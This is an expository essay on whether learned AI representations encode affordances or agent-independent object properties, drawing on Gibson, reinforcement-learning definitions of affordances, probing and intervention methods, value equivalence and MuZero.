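# Do Learned AI Representations Encode Affordances or Agent-Independent Object Properties?

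## What separates an affordance from an object property?

An affordance is an action that an object or place makes possible for an agent with a particular body and skills, whether or not the agent ever takes it. A chair affords sitting to an adult, and water affords swimming to a fish. The term comes from psychologists of perception, who contrast affordances with properties an object keeps regardless of who sees or handles it, such as its width, colour and position in the room. Neural networks that steer robots, play board games or predict what a camera will record next also need information about the things around them, and the patterns of internal activity that carry this information are called representations. We cannot tell from a network's behaviour alone whether its representations encode affordances or agent-independent properties.

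A robot arm with a gripper that opens to 10 cm can grasp a cup that is 8 cm wide. If the gripper is replaced with one that opens to only 6 cm, the robot can no longer pick up the cup that way, although the cup's width hasn't changed. The width is an agent-independent property, while the graspability is an affordance because it also depends on the gripper. A network that controls the arm could represent the cup's width and later compare it with the gripper's opening, or it could represent only whether the cup fits. As long as the gripper stays the same, the arm will reach for the same cups in both cases.

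### Gibson's account

In his 1979 chapter *The Theory of Affordances*, the psychologist James J. Gibson described affordances as what the environment "offers the animal, what it provides or furnishes". His first example is the ground. A surface supports an animal if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, extended enough and rigid enough. A physicist could measure all four properties in standard units, but whether a surface is extended and rigid enough depends on the animal's size and weight. The surface of a pond therefore supports a water bug but not a heavy land animal. If a supporting surface is also at the height of a person's knees, it affords sitting to that person, whatever its colour or texture. Similarly, an object is graspable if it has opposite surfaces closer together than the span of the hand, so a person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one.

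Gibson also held that affordances do not depend on what the agent wants. In his example, a postbox affords posting to any letter-writing human in a community with a postal system, whether or not that person has a letter to post. The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka had held that a postbox invites posting only when the person has a letter to post, but Gibson treated this attraction as separate from the affordance and temporary. Affordances are also independent of perception, because observers can misperceive them. Infants who can crawl often refuse to cross a sturdy sheet of glass laid over a drop, although the glass would hold them, and adults walk into closed glass doors. A network can likewise misrepresent an affordance, for example by classing a cup as graspable when the gripper will slip off it.

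Gibson also thought that people normally notice what an object affords, though they can report its size or colour when an experimenter asks, and that infants notice affordances before they can pick out these separate qualities. That is one possible answer, for animals, to the question now asked about networks. But Gibson and the developmental psychologist Eleanor J. Gibson founded ecological psychology, which *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* (Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso, 2018) describes as non-representational. In this view, perceivers pick up information that already exists in the structure of light and have no need to build an inner model from it. Anyone who asks whether a network represents affordances is therefore using Gibson's term without much of his theory of perception. The term still applies, since whether a hand fits around a cup does not depend on how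 the person perceives that it fits.

### Disposition or relation?

Theorists still disagree about what kind of thing an affordance is. Gibson wrote that it is neither an objective nor a subjective property, "or it is both if you like", and later theorists have tried to give a clearer answer.

Michael Turvey and others at the University of Connecticut took affordances to be dispositions of things in the environment. Turvey, Shaw and colleagues argued in *Ecological laws of perceiving and acting* (1981) that laws connect organisms with what their surroundings afford. Salt is soluble even when dry, and it dissolves when it meets water. On this view, the cup is graspable in the same way, and the robot has a matching capacity, which Turvey's school calls an effectivity. The grasp happens when the cup and a suitable hand meet under the right circumstances.

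Lobo and colleagues report two objections to the account of affordances as dispositions of the environment. Thomas Stoffregen argues that affordances belong to the animal and the environment together, not to the environment alone. Anthony Chemero points out that salt in water always dissolves under the right conditions, whereas an animal with every ability it needs sometimes fails. He therefore takes an affordance to be a relation between an agent's abilities and features of its situation, since abilities can fail. Lobo and colleagues object that this introduces a norm for how the action should go, which conflicts with the strict lawfulness on which Gibson's direct perception depends. Malo and Prié (2024), in *Reaching conceptual stability by re-articulating empirical and theoretical work on affordances*, ask how anyone could perceive the affordance that would let them acquire an ability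 if that affordance exists only in relation to the ability. One proposed compromise uses dispositions to describe what a habitat affords a typical member of a species, and relations to describe what surroundings afford an individual with its own skills, but Malo and Prié find no consensus.

Research on networks can leave much of this open, because the rival accounts agree about the gripper swap. A robot given a narrower hand can no longer grasp the cup, whether because a disposition lacks its partner or because a relation no longer holds. The accounts differ over the fumbling robot, which grasps the cup nine times in ten, and here Chemero's version looks more useful. On Turvey's version, "graspable by a hand that opens to 10 cm" is a fixed fact about the cup, and for simple shapes it amounts to being less than 10 cm wide. So for an agent whose body never changes, an affordance and a threshold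 on an ordinary property can pick out exactly the same objects, and researchers have to vary the body to tell the two apart.

### Stairs and legs

In a 1984 experiment described by Lobo and colleagues, William Warren showed short and tall participants steps of different heights and asked whether they could climb them. The critical height, which participants judged climbable half the time, was greater in centimetres for the tall group. When Warren divided this height by leg length, the difference between the groups disappeared, and it came out at about 0.88 of a person's leg length.

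Someone with legs 100 cm long can climb a step up to 88 cm high, while someone with 80 cm legs can manage only about 70 cm. The same 75 cm riser is therefore climbable for the first person but not for the second.

Warren's biomechanical model sets the highest step a person can climb at leg length plus upper leg length minus lower leg length. When a person stands on one leg, the hip is one leg length off the ground. If the person could raise the other thigh straight up, the knee would be one thigh length above the hip, and the lower leg would hang down from there, putting the foot at the height the formula gives. For a 100 cm leg with 44 cm above the knee and 56 cm below it, the limit is 100 + 44 − 56 = 88 cm. Among older adults, leg length alone predicts the limit poorly because leg strength has also declined, which fits a definition of affordances that includes skills and abilities as well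 as the body.

Warren's participants judged whether risers were climbable, and their judgements varied with their leg length. A perceiver who registered the height of the riser and then compared it with leg length would give the same answers as one who registered the ratio directly, so the data do not show that people perceive climbability without perceiving height. In both people and robots, behaviour that fits an affordance does not establish whether the internal representation encodes the affordance itself or the separate properties from which it can be computed.

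### Four kinds of content

Research on robots and game-playing networks often uses one label for everything connected with action, but at least four kinds of content need separate names. The table returns to the example of the robot with the 10 cm gripper and its cup, with one thing changed in each of the last three columns.

| Kind of content | Example | Robot moves along the table | Gripper now opens to only 6 cm | Instruction becomes "leave the cup alone" |
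|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-independent property | The cup is 8 cm wide | Same | Same | Same |
| Agent-relative property | The cup is 30 cm to the left of the gripper | Changes | Same | Same |
| Affordance | The gripper can close around the cup | Same while the cup stays in reach | Changes | Same |
| Planned action | The gripper is about to close around the cup | May change | Changes | Changes |

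Affordances and planned actions are the easiest pair to confuse, since a robot that is about to grasp a cup can usually grasp it. Changing the instruction separates them. If the robot is told to leave the cup alone, it drops the plan, but the cup is still graspable, as with Gibson's postbox. A board game has the same four kinds: there is a white disc on this square, that disc is mine, I may legally play over there, and I am about to play over there. The robot's joint angles fit none of the four kinds because they describe only its body, although they correlate with nearly everything it does.

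Careful writers also group agent-independent facts with agent-dependent ones. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, ask what a robot must know to obey the request "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile". They list spatial knowledge, object properties, action plans, and the intentions of the person asking. Spatial knowledge, for them, includes both where the cup is and whether the robot can reach it from its current position. This grouping is harmless for their purposes, but the cup's location is the same for every robot in the building, while its reachability depends on the arm. Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, distinguish the two more firmly. They treat recognizing affordances as a separate capability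 from dividing a scene into objects and understanding how objects behave. They also insist that the three work together in animals, so the conceptual distinction does not guarantee separate mechanisms.

Agent-relative properties are harder to distinguish from affordances, because an egocentric frame of reference already includes the agent. The cup's egocentric position is found by subtracting the robot's position from the cup's and rotating the result to match the robot's heading. This calculation doesn't take into account what the robot can do. If an arm with a 50 cm reach is replaced by one with a 30 cm reach, mounted in the same spot, the cup is still 30 cm to the left and 20 cm ahead, about 36 cm away. Only the first arm can reach it, so the affordance changes while the egocentric coordinates stay the same, which means the coordinates cannot be the affordance.

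Egocentric coordinates are one ingredient of an affordance. Dividing the cup's distance by the arm's reach puts the cup at 0.72 arm lengths for the long arm and 1.2 for the short one, and anything beyond 1 is out of reach. Warren did the same with stairs, measuring them in units of the body and looking for the point where an action stops being possible. A network might compute only room coordinates, or it might go on to egocentric coordinates, a body-scaled ratio, or the final answer about whether the cup is reachable.

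### A formal definition

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and reward, has a definition of affordances exact enough to compute. Its setting is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a rule that gives the probability of every next state once the agent has acted. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, add one more element, the intent of an action, meaning the result that the action is supposed to have. Write I(s, a) for the intended distribution over next states when the agent takes action a in state s, and P(s, a) for the distribution that really follows. The action is afforded in that state if

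d( I(s, a), P(s, a) ) ≤ ε

where ε is a tolerance between 0 and 1, and d is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each outcome. The affordance set is the set of all state-action pairs that pass.

Suppose the intent of "grasp" is that the cup ends up in the gripper, with certainty. The wide gripper succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the cup on the table. The distance is then ½(|1 − 0.9| + |0 − 0.1|) = 0.1, so grasping is afforded at a tolerance of 0.2 but not at 0.05. The narrow gripper never succeeds, so its distance is 1 and grasping is not afforded at any tolerance below 1. This makes the failure of Chemero's fumbling animal a matter of degree. The paper's own example is a grid of cells with walls, where "move left" is afforded everywhere except in the cells directly to the right of a wall.

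The formula contains no reward, so an affordance does not depend on whether the outcome benefits the agent. Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine, which affords making coffee even to an agent with an upset stomach who would be worse off for drinking it. The formula also does not specify which action the agent will choose, which keeps affordances separate from plans. It has no separate term for the agent's body, but hand span and leg length affect P, since closing a different gripper has different effects.

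Someone or something must supply the formula's intents and tolerance. Khetarpal and colleagues allow this to be a human, a planner or a learning process, whereas Gibson's account has no such requirement. In experiments, the affordances a researcher might check a network against therefore depend partly on the researcher's own choices, even for a given scene.

The definition was meant to speed up planning, since an agent that considers only afforded actions has less to search and learn. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that an agent which plans as though every intent came true loses at most 2εγR/(1 − γ)² in value, where ε is the tolerance, R is the largest possible reward, and γ, the discount factor, sets how much future rewards count. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, total value cannot exceed 10. A tolerance of 0.01 limits the loss to 1.8, but a tolerance of 0.1, as in the fumbling gripper example, gives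 a limit of 18, which guarantees nothing because it is larger than the maximum value.

Single actions are a poor fit for robots, whose elementary actions are tiny joint movements. *Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) therefore extends the definition to options, which are stretches of behaviour with a starting condition, an internal rule for acting and a stopping condition. The intent now covers the whole course of events. In the paper's example, a taxi can drop off a passenger only if there is one in the cab. Under this definition, affordances depend on the agent's skill as well as its body. If the hand is wide enough but the grasping routine is clumsy, the option fails and grasping the cup is not afforded.

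It also makes affordances depend on how much an option includes. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot hand next to a block and the same hand across the room. Picking up the block is an affordance in the first situation but not in the second, where the hand closes on air. Had the option been "go over and pick up the block", both situations might have qualified. The paper also proves that agents able to achieve such intents must contain a partial model of the world. It divides intents into those that rest on how the robot is built, such as picking up an unobstructed red block, and those specific to a task, such as stacking the red block on a blue one. The description of the second group departs from Gibson. The paper notes that stacking may be useless or wrong if the task is to put every block in a box, but the robot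 could still stack them, so by the logic of the coffee machine the affordance remains.

### Policies, VLAs and world models

A policy is a rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions, often by assigning probabilities to the possible actions. In current robots and game-playing systems, the policy is usually a neural network. Because the network outputs a planned action, it must carry information about that action somewhere before the last layer. Finding this information is therefore not evidence that the network represents an affordance.

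A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction ("put the cup on the shelf") into movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on large amounts of text and images, then train it further on robot data. Pezzulo and colleagues call this training largely passive because people select the data, rather than the learner gathering it by acting. Recordings of robots at work contain only the actions that were taken, so they omit affordances that nobody acted on.

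A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change. It compresses observations into an internal state and uses that state, usually with the agent's action, to predict the next one. In *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics*, Taniguchi, Murata and colleagues (2023) warn that the "world" is the world from the robot's point of view, not the impartial map the name suggests. It is closer to what the biologist Jakob von Uexküll called an *Umwelt*, the surroundings as a species perceives them through its own senses.

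World models complicate the search for affordances because they can provide everything needed to work out that a cup is graspable, even if none of their internal activity represented "graspable" before the query. Given the current scene and the action "grasp", a world model predicts where the cup will be, and we can apply the formula above by comparing that prediction with the intent. The model could have represented the cup's width, the gripper's opening and some physics instead. To find out what it did represent, researchers have to read its internal activity with probes or alter that activity through interventions.

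## How could one tell which of the two a network encodes?

Researchers can read a network's internal activity, usually with a linear probe, or they can change the activity and watch what the robot does. Neither method can distinguish an affordance from an agent-independent property if the two always occur together in the scenes the researchers use.

### How a linear probe works

At any moment, each layer of a network holds a list of numbers, its activity, which we can write as a vector h. To probe for the width of a cup, a researcher runs the network on many scenes and records h and the true width w for each. The network itself stays unchanged. The researcher then looks for one weight per entry of h (together the vector a) and a constant b, so that the estimate

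ŵ = a·h + b

comes as close as possible to w. For a yes-or-no quantity such as "graspable", the probe computes the same kind of weighted sum and outputs "yes" when it is above zero.

The score comes from scenes that played no part in the fitting. For width, the usual measure is

R² = 1 − Σ(w − ŵ)² / Σ(w − w̄)²

where w̄ is the average width. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always outputs the average scores 0. For yes-or-no quantities researchers report accuracy, which means little until we compare it with the share of the commoner answer. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fit a separate probe for every quantity at every layer of a VLA and hold back 10% of the data for scoring. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so it is safer to fit and score on different episodes, as Tan, Xu and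 colleagues (2026) do in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*

A probe is trained, so a powerful one could learn to compute a property itself rather than read it from the network. With enough examples, a large network could learn to judge graspability from raw camera pixels, but that wouldn't mean the pixels represent graspability. Linear probes reduce this risk because they can only compute a weighted sum of their inputs.

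### Control tasks and baselines

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from a language network. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kinds of probe to predict that instead. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The equivalent for grasping is to give each mug a random label. If the probe learns those labels almost as well as the true ones, it may be identifying each mug and memorising whether it was graspable.

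*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised network, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe.

Untrained networks provide a baseline for probe scores. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, recount an experiment on the board game Othello in which small nonlinear probes misclassified 1.7% of the squares from a trained network but only 26.2% from a random one. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why probes do so well on random networks. A random network mixes its inputs in many nonlinear ways, and with enough mixtures some weighted sum of them approximates almost any smooth quantity. When they probed a vision network for the positions of figures in drawn scenes, the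 trained version gave an average R² of 0.88. The untrained version gave 0.33, or 0.66 once they tuned the probe's settings, so without this baseline a score of 0.66 might be mistaken for evidence that the network had learned the positions.

A probe score well above every baseline shows only that the information is present. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, yet a probe read it from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Accuracy fell to about 61% in networks that started without pretrained word representations, so much of the information came from those representations. VLAs inherit far more from their image and text training, so a probe may be able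 to read a cup's width from a VLA even if the model learned nothing about width while learning to move the arm.

Linear probes can also largely miss a property that a network uses. Tan and colleagues found networks whose predictions about a sliding object depended on its drag, although linear probes could recover drag only weakly. Researchers therefore have to intervene on a network to learn what it uses.

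### Steering, ablation and patching

In steering, the researcher adds a vector to the activity while the network runs. The probe for width supplies a direction, its weight vector a, and Buurmeijer and colleagues use the smallest shift that moves the probe's output to a chosen target:

h′ = h + (target − ŵ) a / ‖a‖²

Steering a network's activations along a probe's direction guarantees only that the probe's output will change. Whether the robot then treats the cup as narrower must be observed separately. If every narrow cup in the probe's training data was also graspable, the direction may mix width with graspability, and steering along it cannot show which of them changed the arm's movement.

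Ablation is meant to remove information instead of altering it. The simplest version deletes the part of h along the probe's direction, and researchers often take a drop in performance as evidence that the network needed the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this version usually fails to remove the information. Suppose a network stores a cup's width twice, so that h = (w, w), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, w), from which a newly fitted probe reads the width perfectly. The robot's behaviour may collapse or stay the same, depending on which copy the later layers read, but the network still encodes the width in both cases. Jiang saw this in small networks that track how deeply brackets nest. Deleting one direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe still read the depth without error.

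A more thorough method repeats the cycle of fitting a probe and deleting its direction until no new linear probe beats chance. Deleting many directions can itself damage the network's performance, so researchers also delete an equal number of random ones for comparison. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied this method to the language network BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They found that erasing fine-grained parts of speech cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while deleting as many random directions cut it only to 56.5%. A probe could also detect the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy.

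*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a method in which the researcher copies activity from one run of a network into another. With a robot, the researcher would record a layer's activity in an episode with a small cup, then overwrite the same layer with that recording in an episode with a large cup. If the robot then reaches for the large cup, the copied activity was sufficient to produce the reach. The reverse copy, from the large-cup episode into the small-cup one, tests whether the original activity was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patch tests only what differs between the two runs. The small cup is both narrower and easier to grasp, so this patch cannot show whether the layer encodes width or graspability.

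*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching part of a layer can also produce an effect that the network never produces on its own. Suppose a layer has two entries. The first is 1 for small cups and −1 for large ones, but later layers do not use it. The second would make the robot grasp if it were 1, but it is always 0. Small cups therefore give (1, 0) and large cups give (−1, 0). Copying only the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from a small-cup run into a large-cup run produces (0, 1), and the robot grasps. Copying the whole layer produces (1, 0), which does not cause a grasp. In one of the paper's language examples, patching the misleading direction reduced the network's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, whereas patching the entire layer changed it by only 8%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) therefore compares partial patches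 with whole-layer patches.

### One gripper, then two

If a robot's only gripper opens to 8 cm, a probe trained on the label "graspable" is also trained on "narrower than 8 cm".

A probe can score well on width even if the network doesn't encode width. Suppose cup widths are spread evenly from 4 to 12 cm, the gripper can hold cups up to 8 cm wide, and the network stores only whether each cup fits. The best width probe outputs 6 cm for every cup that fits and 10 cm for every cup that doesn't. Its errors have a variance of 4²/12, against 8²/12 for the widths themselves, so R² = 1 − 16/64 = 0.75. Scoring the probe only on cups that fit would reveal the problem, because its output is the same for all of them. No similar check can show whether a signal that flips at exactly 8 cm represents "I can grasp this" or a category of cup size, because with one gripper the two are the same signal.

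If the robot gets a second gripper that opens 12 cm, a 10 cm cup becomes graspable while its width stays the same. One can then train a probe with the small gripper and test it with the large one. The probe will still class the cup as ungraspable if it reads width, but will class it as graspable if it reads graspability. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* describes how neuroscientists use the same kind of test on animals' brains, training a decoder under some conditions and scoring it under others.

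The network may still encode graspability even if the probe fails this test. While the opening stayed at 8 cm, a width direction fitted the data as well as a graspability direction, so training could have found either. *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses the same problem, in which a probe trained while a second feature stays fixed may learn a combination of the two features and then give wrong answers once the second one varies.

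The obvious remedy is to train the probe on both grippers, but this leads to a further trap. Suppose one weighted sum of the activity gives the cup's width, w = a·h + b, and another gives the gripper's opening, g = c·h + e. Subtracting them gives

g − w = (c − a)·h + (e − b)

which is also a weighted sum of the activity. The cup fits whenever g − w is above zero, so a linear probe can classify every cup correctly with both grippers, even if the network never compares the two numbers. The camera supplied the width, the joint sensors supplied the opening, and the probe did the subtraction. Jiang points out a similar shortcut with brackets. Nesting depth equals the opening brackets so far minus the closing ones, which makes it cheap to read from any network that keeps the two counts.

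Standard controls don't catch this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addressed a related problem in a language model, where a state's position in a chain of reasoning predicted much of the outcome. It shuffled the labels among states at the same position. For cups, one would shuffle the "graspable" labels among cups of equal width. With one gripper this changes nothing, because cups of equal width always have the same label. With two grippers it randomizes the labels of the 10 cm cups, whose label depends on the gripper. The gap between the real and shuffled scores then shows how much the network's activity predicts beyond what width does, though the activity could be adding only the gripper's opening.

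### What a decisive test needs

The difference g − w is the clearance, the room left over when the gripper is fully open. This agent-relative property varies smoothly, while graspability has a threshold. Replacing a 5 cm cup with a 7 cm one reduces the clearance of an 8 cm gripper from 3 cm to 1 cm, but both cups are graspable. Replacing the 7 cm cup with a 9 cm one changes the width by the same amount, but the new cup is too wide to grasp. With the 12 cm gripper, the threshold lies between 11 and 13 cm.

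Two scenes can't differ in graspability alone, because graspability changes only when the cup or the gripper changes. Researchers therefore have to compare changes that cross the threshold between graspable and ungraspable with changes of the same size that don't. The table shows how five signals would respond for a robot that attempts a grasp only when it can succeed. The instruction is "pick up the cup" in every column except the last, which starts from a cup that fits the gripper.

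| Signal | 5 cm cup becomes 7 cm (8 cm gripper) | 7 cm cup becomes 9 cm (8 cm gripper) | Gripper goes from 8 to 12 cm (10 cm cup) | Instruction becomes "leave the cup alone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | Changes | Changes | Same | Same |
| Gripper opening | Same | Same | Changes | Same |
| Clearance | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Graspability | Same | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Plan to grasp | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |

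Only graspability has the pattern in the fourth row, so an experiment has to include all four changes. The body must vary while the scene stays fixed, and the network must be able to sense the change through a camera or the joint readings. Vakalis (2026) argues in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* that information cannot enter a network's internal state unless some training signal can identify it. Because a new gripper also looks different, the experiment should include a swap that alters only the appearance, such as painting the fingers of the 8 cm gripper, to rule out signals that track appearance instead of graspability.

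The width must also vary while graspability stays fixed. The scoring method matters here because a probe's accuracy can be 100% whether the network stores a yes-or-no graspability signal or only the object's width and the gripper's opening. Regression onto a label of 1 for graspable and 0 for not graspable can distinguish the two cases. If clearances range evenly from −4 to +4 cm with each gripper, the best weighted sum of width and opening reaches an R² of only 0.75, by the same arithmetic as before, while a stored yes-or-no signal would allow an R² of 1. Random nonlinear mixtures of width and opening can also raise R², so the untrained network is still needed as a baseline.

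The subtraction problem does not arise for some affordances. An arm with a 50 cm reach, mounted in the middle of a table, can touch everything inside a circle. No straight line separates the inside of a circle from the outside, so a linear probe cannot get reachability from the cup's two coordinates alone. If the probe reads reachability much better from a trained network than from an untrained one, training has probably led the network to compute something like distance.

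The labels have to cover actions that the robot could take but doesn't, which recordings of robots at work leave out. In a simulator, a researcher can return to the same moment, make the robot attempt the grasp, record whether it succeeds, and then discard the attempt. Under Khetarpal and colleagues' definition, an attempt succeeds if its outcome is within a set tolerance of the intended result. The scenes should include graspable cups that the robot is told to ignore and cups that it is told to pick up but can't.

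Interventions then have to show that behaviour depends on the signal. Suppose a 10 cm cup is in front of the 8 cm gripper, and a researcher raises the network's represented opening to 12 cm without changing the real gripper. A robot that decides by width alone will still not try to grasp the cup. One that compares width with opening should try, and should stop trying if the researcher also raises the represented width to 14 cm. This tests whether the network itself computes the difference between width and opening or only the probe does.

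If the network has a separate graspability signal, switching it on should make the robot attempt the grasp without changing other behaviour that depends on width, such as how far the arm swings out to pass the cup. If the robot has been told to leave the cup alone, switching the signal on should have no effect. If the hand goes to the cup anyway, the researcher has probably edited a plan to grasp the cup rather than a representation of graspability.

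### How to interpret the results

The network relies on an agent-independent property if a probe can read the object's width at every layer, no signal has a threshold that moves with the gripper, and the robot's choices follow edits to width but not to the gripper's opening. Such a network may still grasp well if the robot has only ever had one gripper, because the rule "narrower than 8 cm" can be enough. The robot will keep using that rule after someone changes the gripper.

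The opposite result would be a threshold that shifts when the gripper changes, persists when the instruction changes and controls grasping, in a layer where no probe can distinguish a 5 cm cup from a 7 cm one. That layer would encode the affordance but not the width. An earlier layer might still encode the width, so the result would apply to that layer, not the whole network.

A network may encode both kinds of content, in which case researchers have to intervene to determine what each contributes. Heimersheim and Nanda describe how redundancy can mislead such tests. If either signal is enough to trigger a grasp, removing one has no effect, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. If the grasp needs both, restoring only one has no effect. The remedy is to edit the signals separately and then together. The answer may also vary between training runs.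 Vakalis trained networks in which two routes could supply the same variable, and near the point where the second route became detectable, identical training set-ups gave different results from run to run.

A network may also encode the object's width and the gripper's opening without encoding a threshold between graspable and ungraspable objects. If editing each one changes what the robot does, the later layers compare them, and the network computes graspability only as a step in producing the movement. If neither edit changes what the robot does, the probe found information that the robot doesn't use for grasping.

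"Neither" is the hardest result to interpret. The robot may rely on something else, such as a remembered position for the cup, but the camera may also be too coarse to show the width, or the network may store the width in a form that no linear probe can read. Tan and colleagues check the sensors by training a separate network to recover each quantity from the raw observations. If that network fails too, a low probe score is weak evidence about the representation. Vakalis allows a test to return "instrument failure" as a result distinct from "neither". In a robot policy, a simple way to check the probes is to test them on the planned action, which the network must carry. If they can't find even that, their failure to find graspability is no evidence that it is absent.

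## What does training require a network to represent?

A network that does its training task well must carry the information the task depends on, and it may discard the rest. Several theorems identify that information for particular kinds of training. Some allow a network to represent physically different objects as the same when the difference doesn't matter to the agent, which favours agent-relative content. Others show that an agent able to reach enough different goals must contain a model of its environment. That model is about the agent's own actions, so these theorems support agent-independent content less than they first appear to.

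### Models that only have to get the values right

In reinforcement learning, a model of the environment consists of the expected reward r for each action in each state and the probabilities of the next state. An agent can use such a model to work out the value of a state, meaning the discounted total of the rewards that will follow. The basic step of this calculation is the Bellman update. It starts from a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state, and it replaces the number for state s with

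T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

where A is the action the policy picks, S′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Repeating the update from any starting v leads to the policy's true values.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should model only what this calculation needs. They call two models value equivalent, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

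T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

where T and T̃ are the updates computed with the two models. The models may disagree about everything else.

Suppose a robot with an 8 cm gripper earns a reward of 1 for picking up a cup, and its "fetch" action brings a 5 cm cup from the shelf. An accurate model predicts the 5 cm cup, while a faulty one predicts a 7 cm cup. Both cups fit the gripper, so v is 1 for both, and with γ = 0.9 the update for "fetch" is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under either model. The two models are therefore value equivalent, and a network could use the same internal state for both cups. A model that predicts a 9 cm cup, which is worth 0, gives an update of 0, so it is not value equivalent to the accurate model. The network has to distinguish cups that fit from cups that don't, but it can discard differences in width within each group.

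That is exactly the affordance, but only because the robot is rewarded for grasping. If it is rewarded for wiping the table instead, and the cups never get in the way, v is the same for all three cups, and a value-equivalent model may not distinguish the graspable ones from the ungraspable one. The cups still differ in their affordances, whether or not grasping is rewarded. Value equivalence favours information relevant to the reward, which coincides with affordances when the reward depends on them.

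*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) narrows the requirement further. It counts two models as equivalent if every policy in a given set has the same value under both. A feature that doesn't affect those values, such as the background of an image, can then behave in any way inside the model. If the model's values match the real environment's for all deterministic policies, a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment.

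The difference between 5 cm and 7 cm is such a feature as long as every policy in the set treats the two cups alike. A policy that picks up only the 5 cm cup would get different rewards from the two cups, so a model has to distinguish them to get that policy's value right.

### What MuZero's latent states contain

MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, learns a model in roughly this way. One network turns an observation into a latent state, a list of numbers. A second network takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. Training compares predicted rewards, values and policies with the results of play and search, but it never requires the latent state to predict the next observation. According to Grimm and colleagues, training MuZero minimises, under mild assumptions, an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence.

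De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained MuZero on MountainCar, a small task in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. The true state is the car's position and velocity. The latent state had four numbers, which they projected into three dimensions. The trained network largely recovered the grid of positions and velocities, although the loss did not require it. It also bent the grid so that low-value states lay on one side and high-value states on the other. Some states with nearly the same position and velocity ended up far apart in the latent space, because the car could get from one to the other only by a long detour.

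This result is consistent with the network encoding either affordances or object properties. Position and velocity describe the agent's own body, and a network that receives two numbers as input can easily preserve them in a four-dimensional latent space. The warping is better evidence, since it shows that training on values changed the geometry of that space even where it did not remove information.

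De Vries and colleagues also traced a single successful run through the latent space in two ways, by encoding every real observation and by encoding only the first and having the model predict the rest. The two paths diverged into different regions, so a probe trained on encoded observations could fail on predicted states even if both carry the same information.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether MuZero's model predicts values accurately in practice. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Predictions a step or two ahead were accurate, but errors grew as the model predicted further ahead, even for the policy that had produced the training data. The researchers then listed every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other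 two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them. Errors in predicted value were larger for less likely sequences.

They also let the program search with its learned model but without its policy network, which normally steers the search towards familiar actions. This failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some degree in Cart Pole, though far worse than a search with the true model.

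Affordances include actions the agent never takes, and MuZero's model is least reliable for those actions. The model would therefore be a poor guide to whether an unusual grasp is possible, even in states where MuZero plans well. *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* measured predicted values and did not examine the latent states directly, so a latent state might still contain information that the model's predictions don't use.

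### Keeping only what the agent can control

Training on an agent's own actions, like training on reward, can strip out detail. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) presents AC-State, an algorithm that uses these actions as its training signal. AC-State is designed to keep control-endogenous information, which includes whatever the agent can control, such as an object a robot arm can move, and whatever affects its control, such as an obstacle in the arm's way. It is designed to discard exogenous information, such as a television playing behind the arm.

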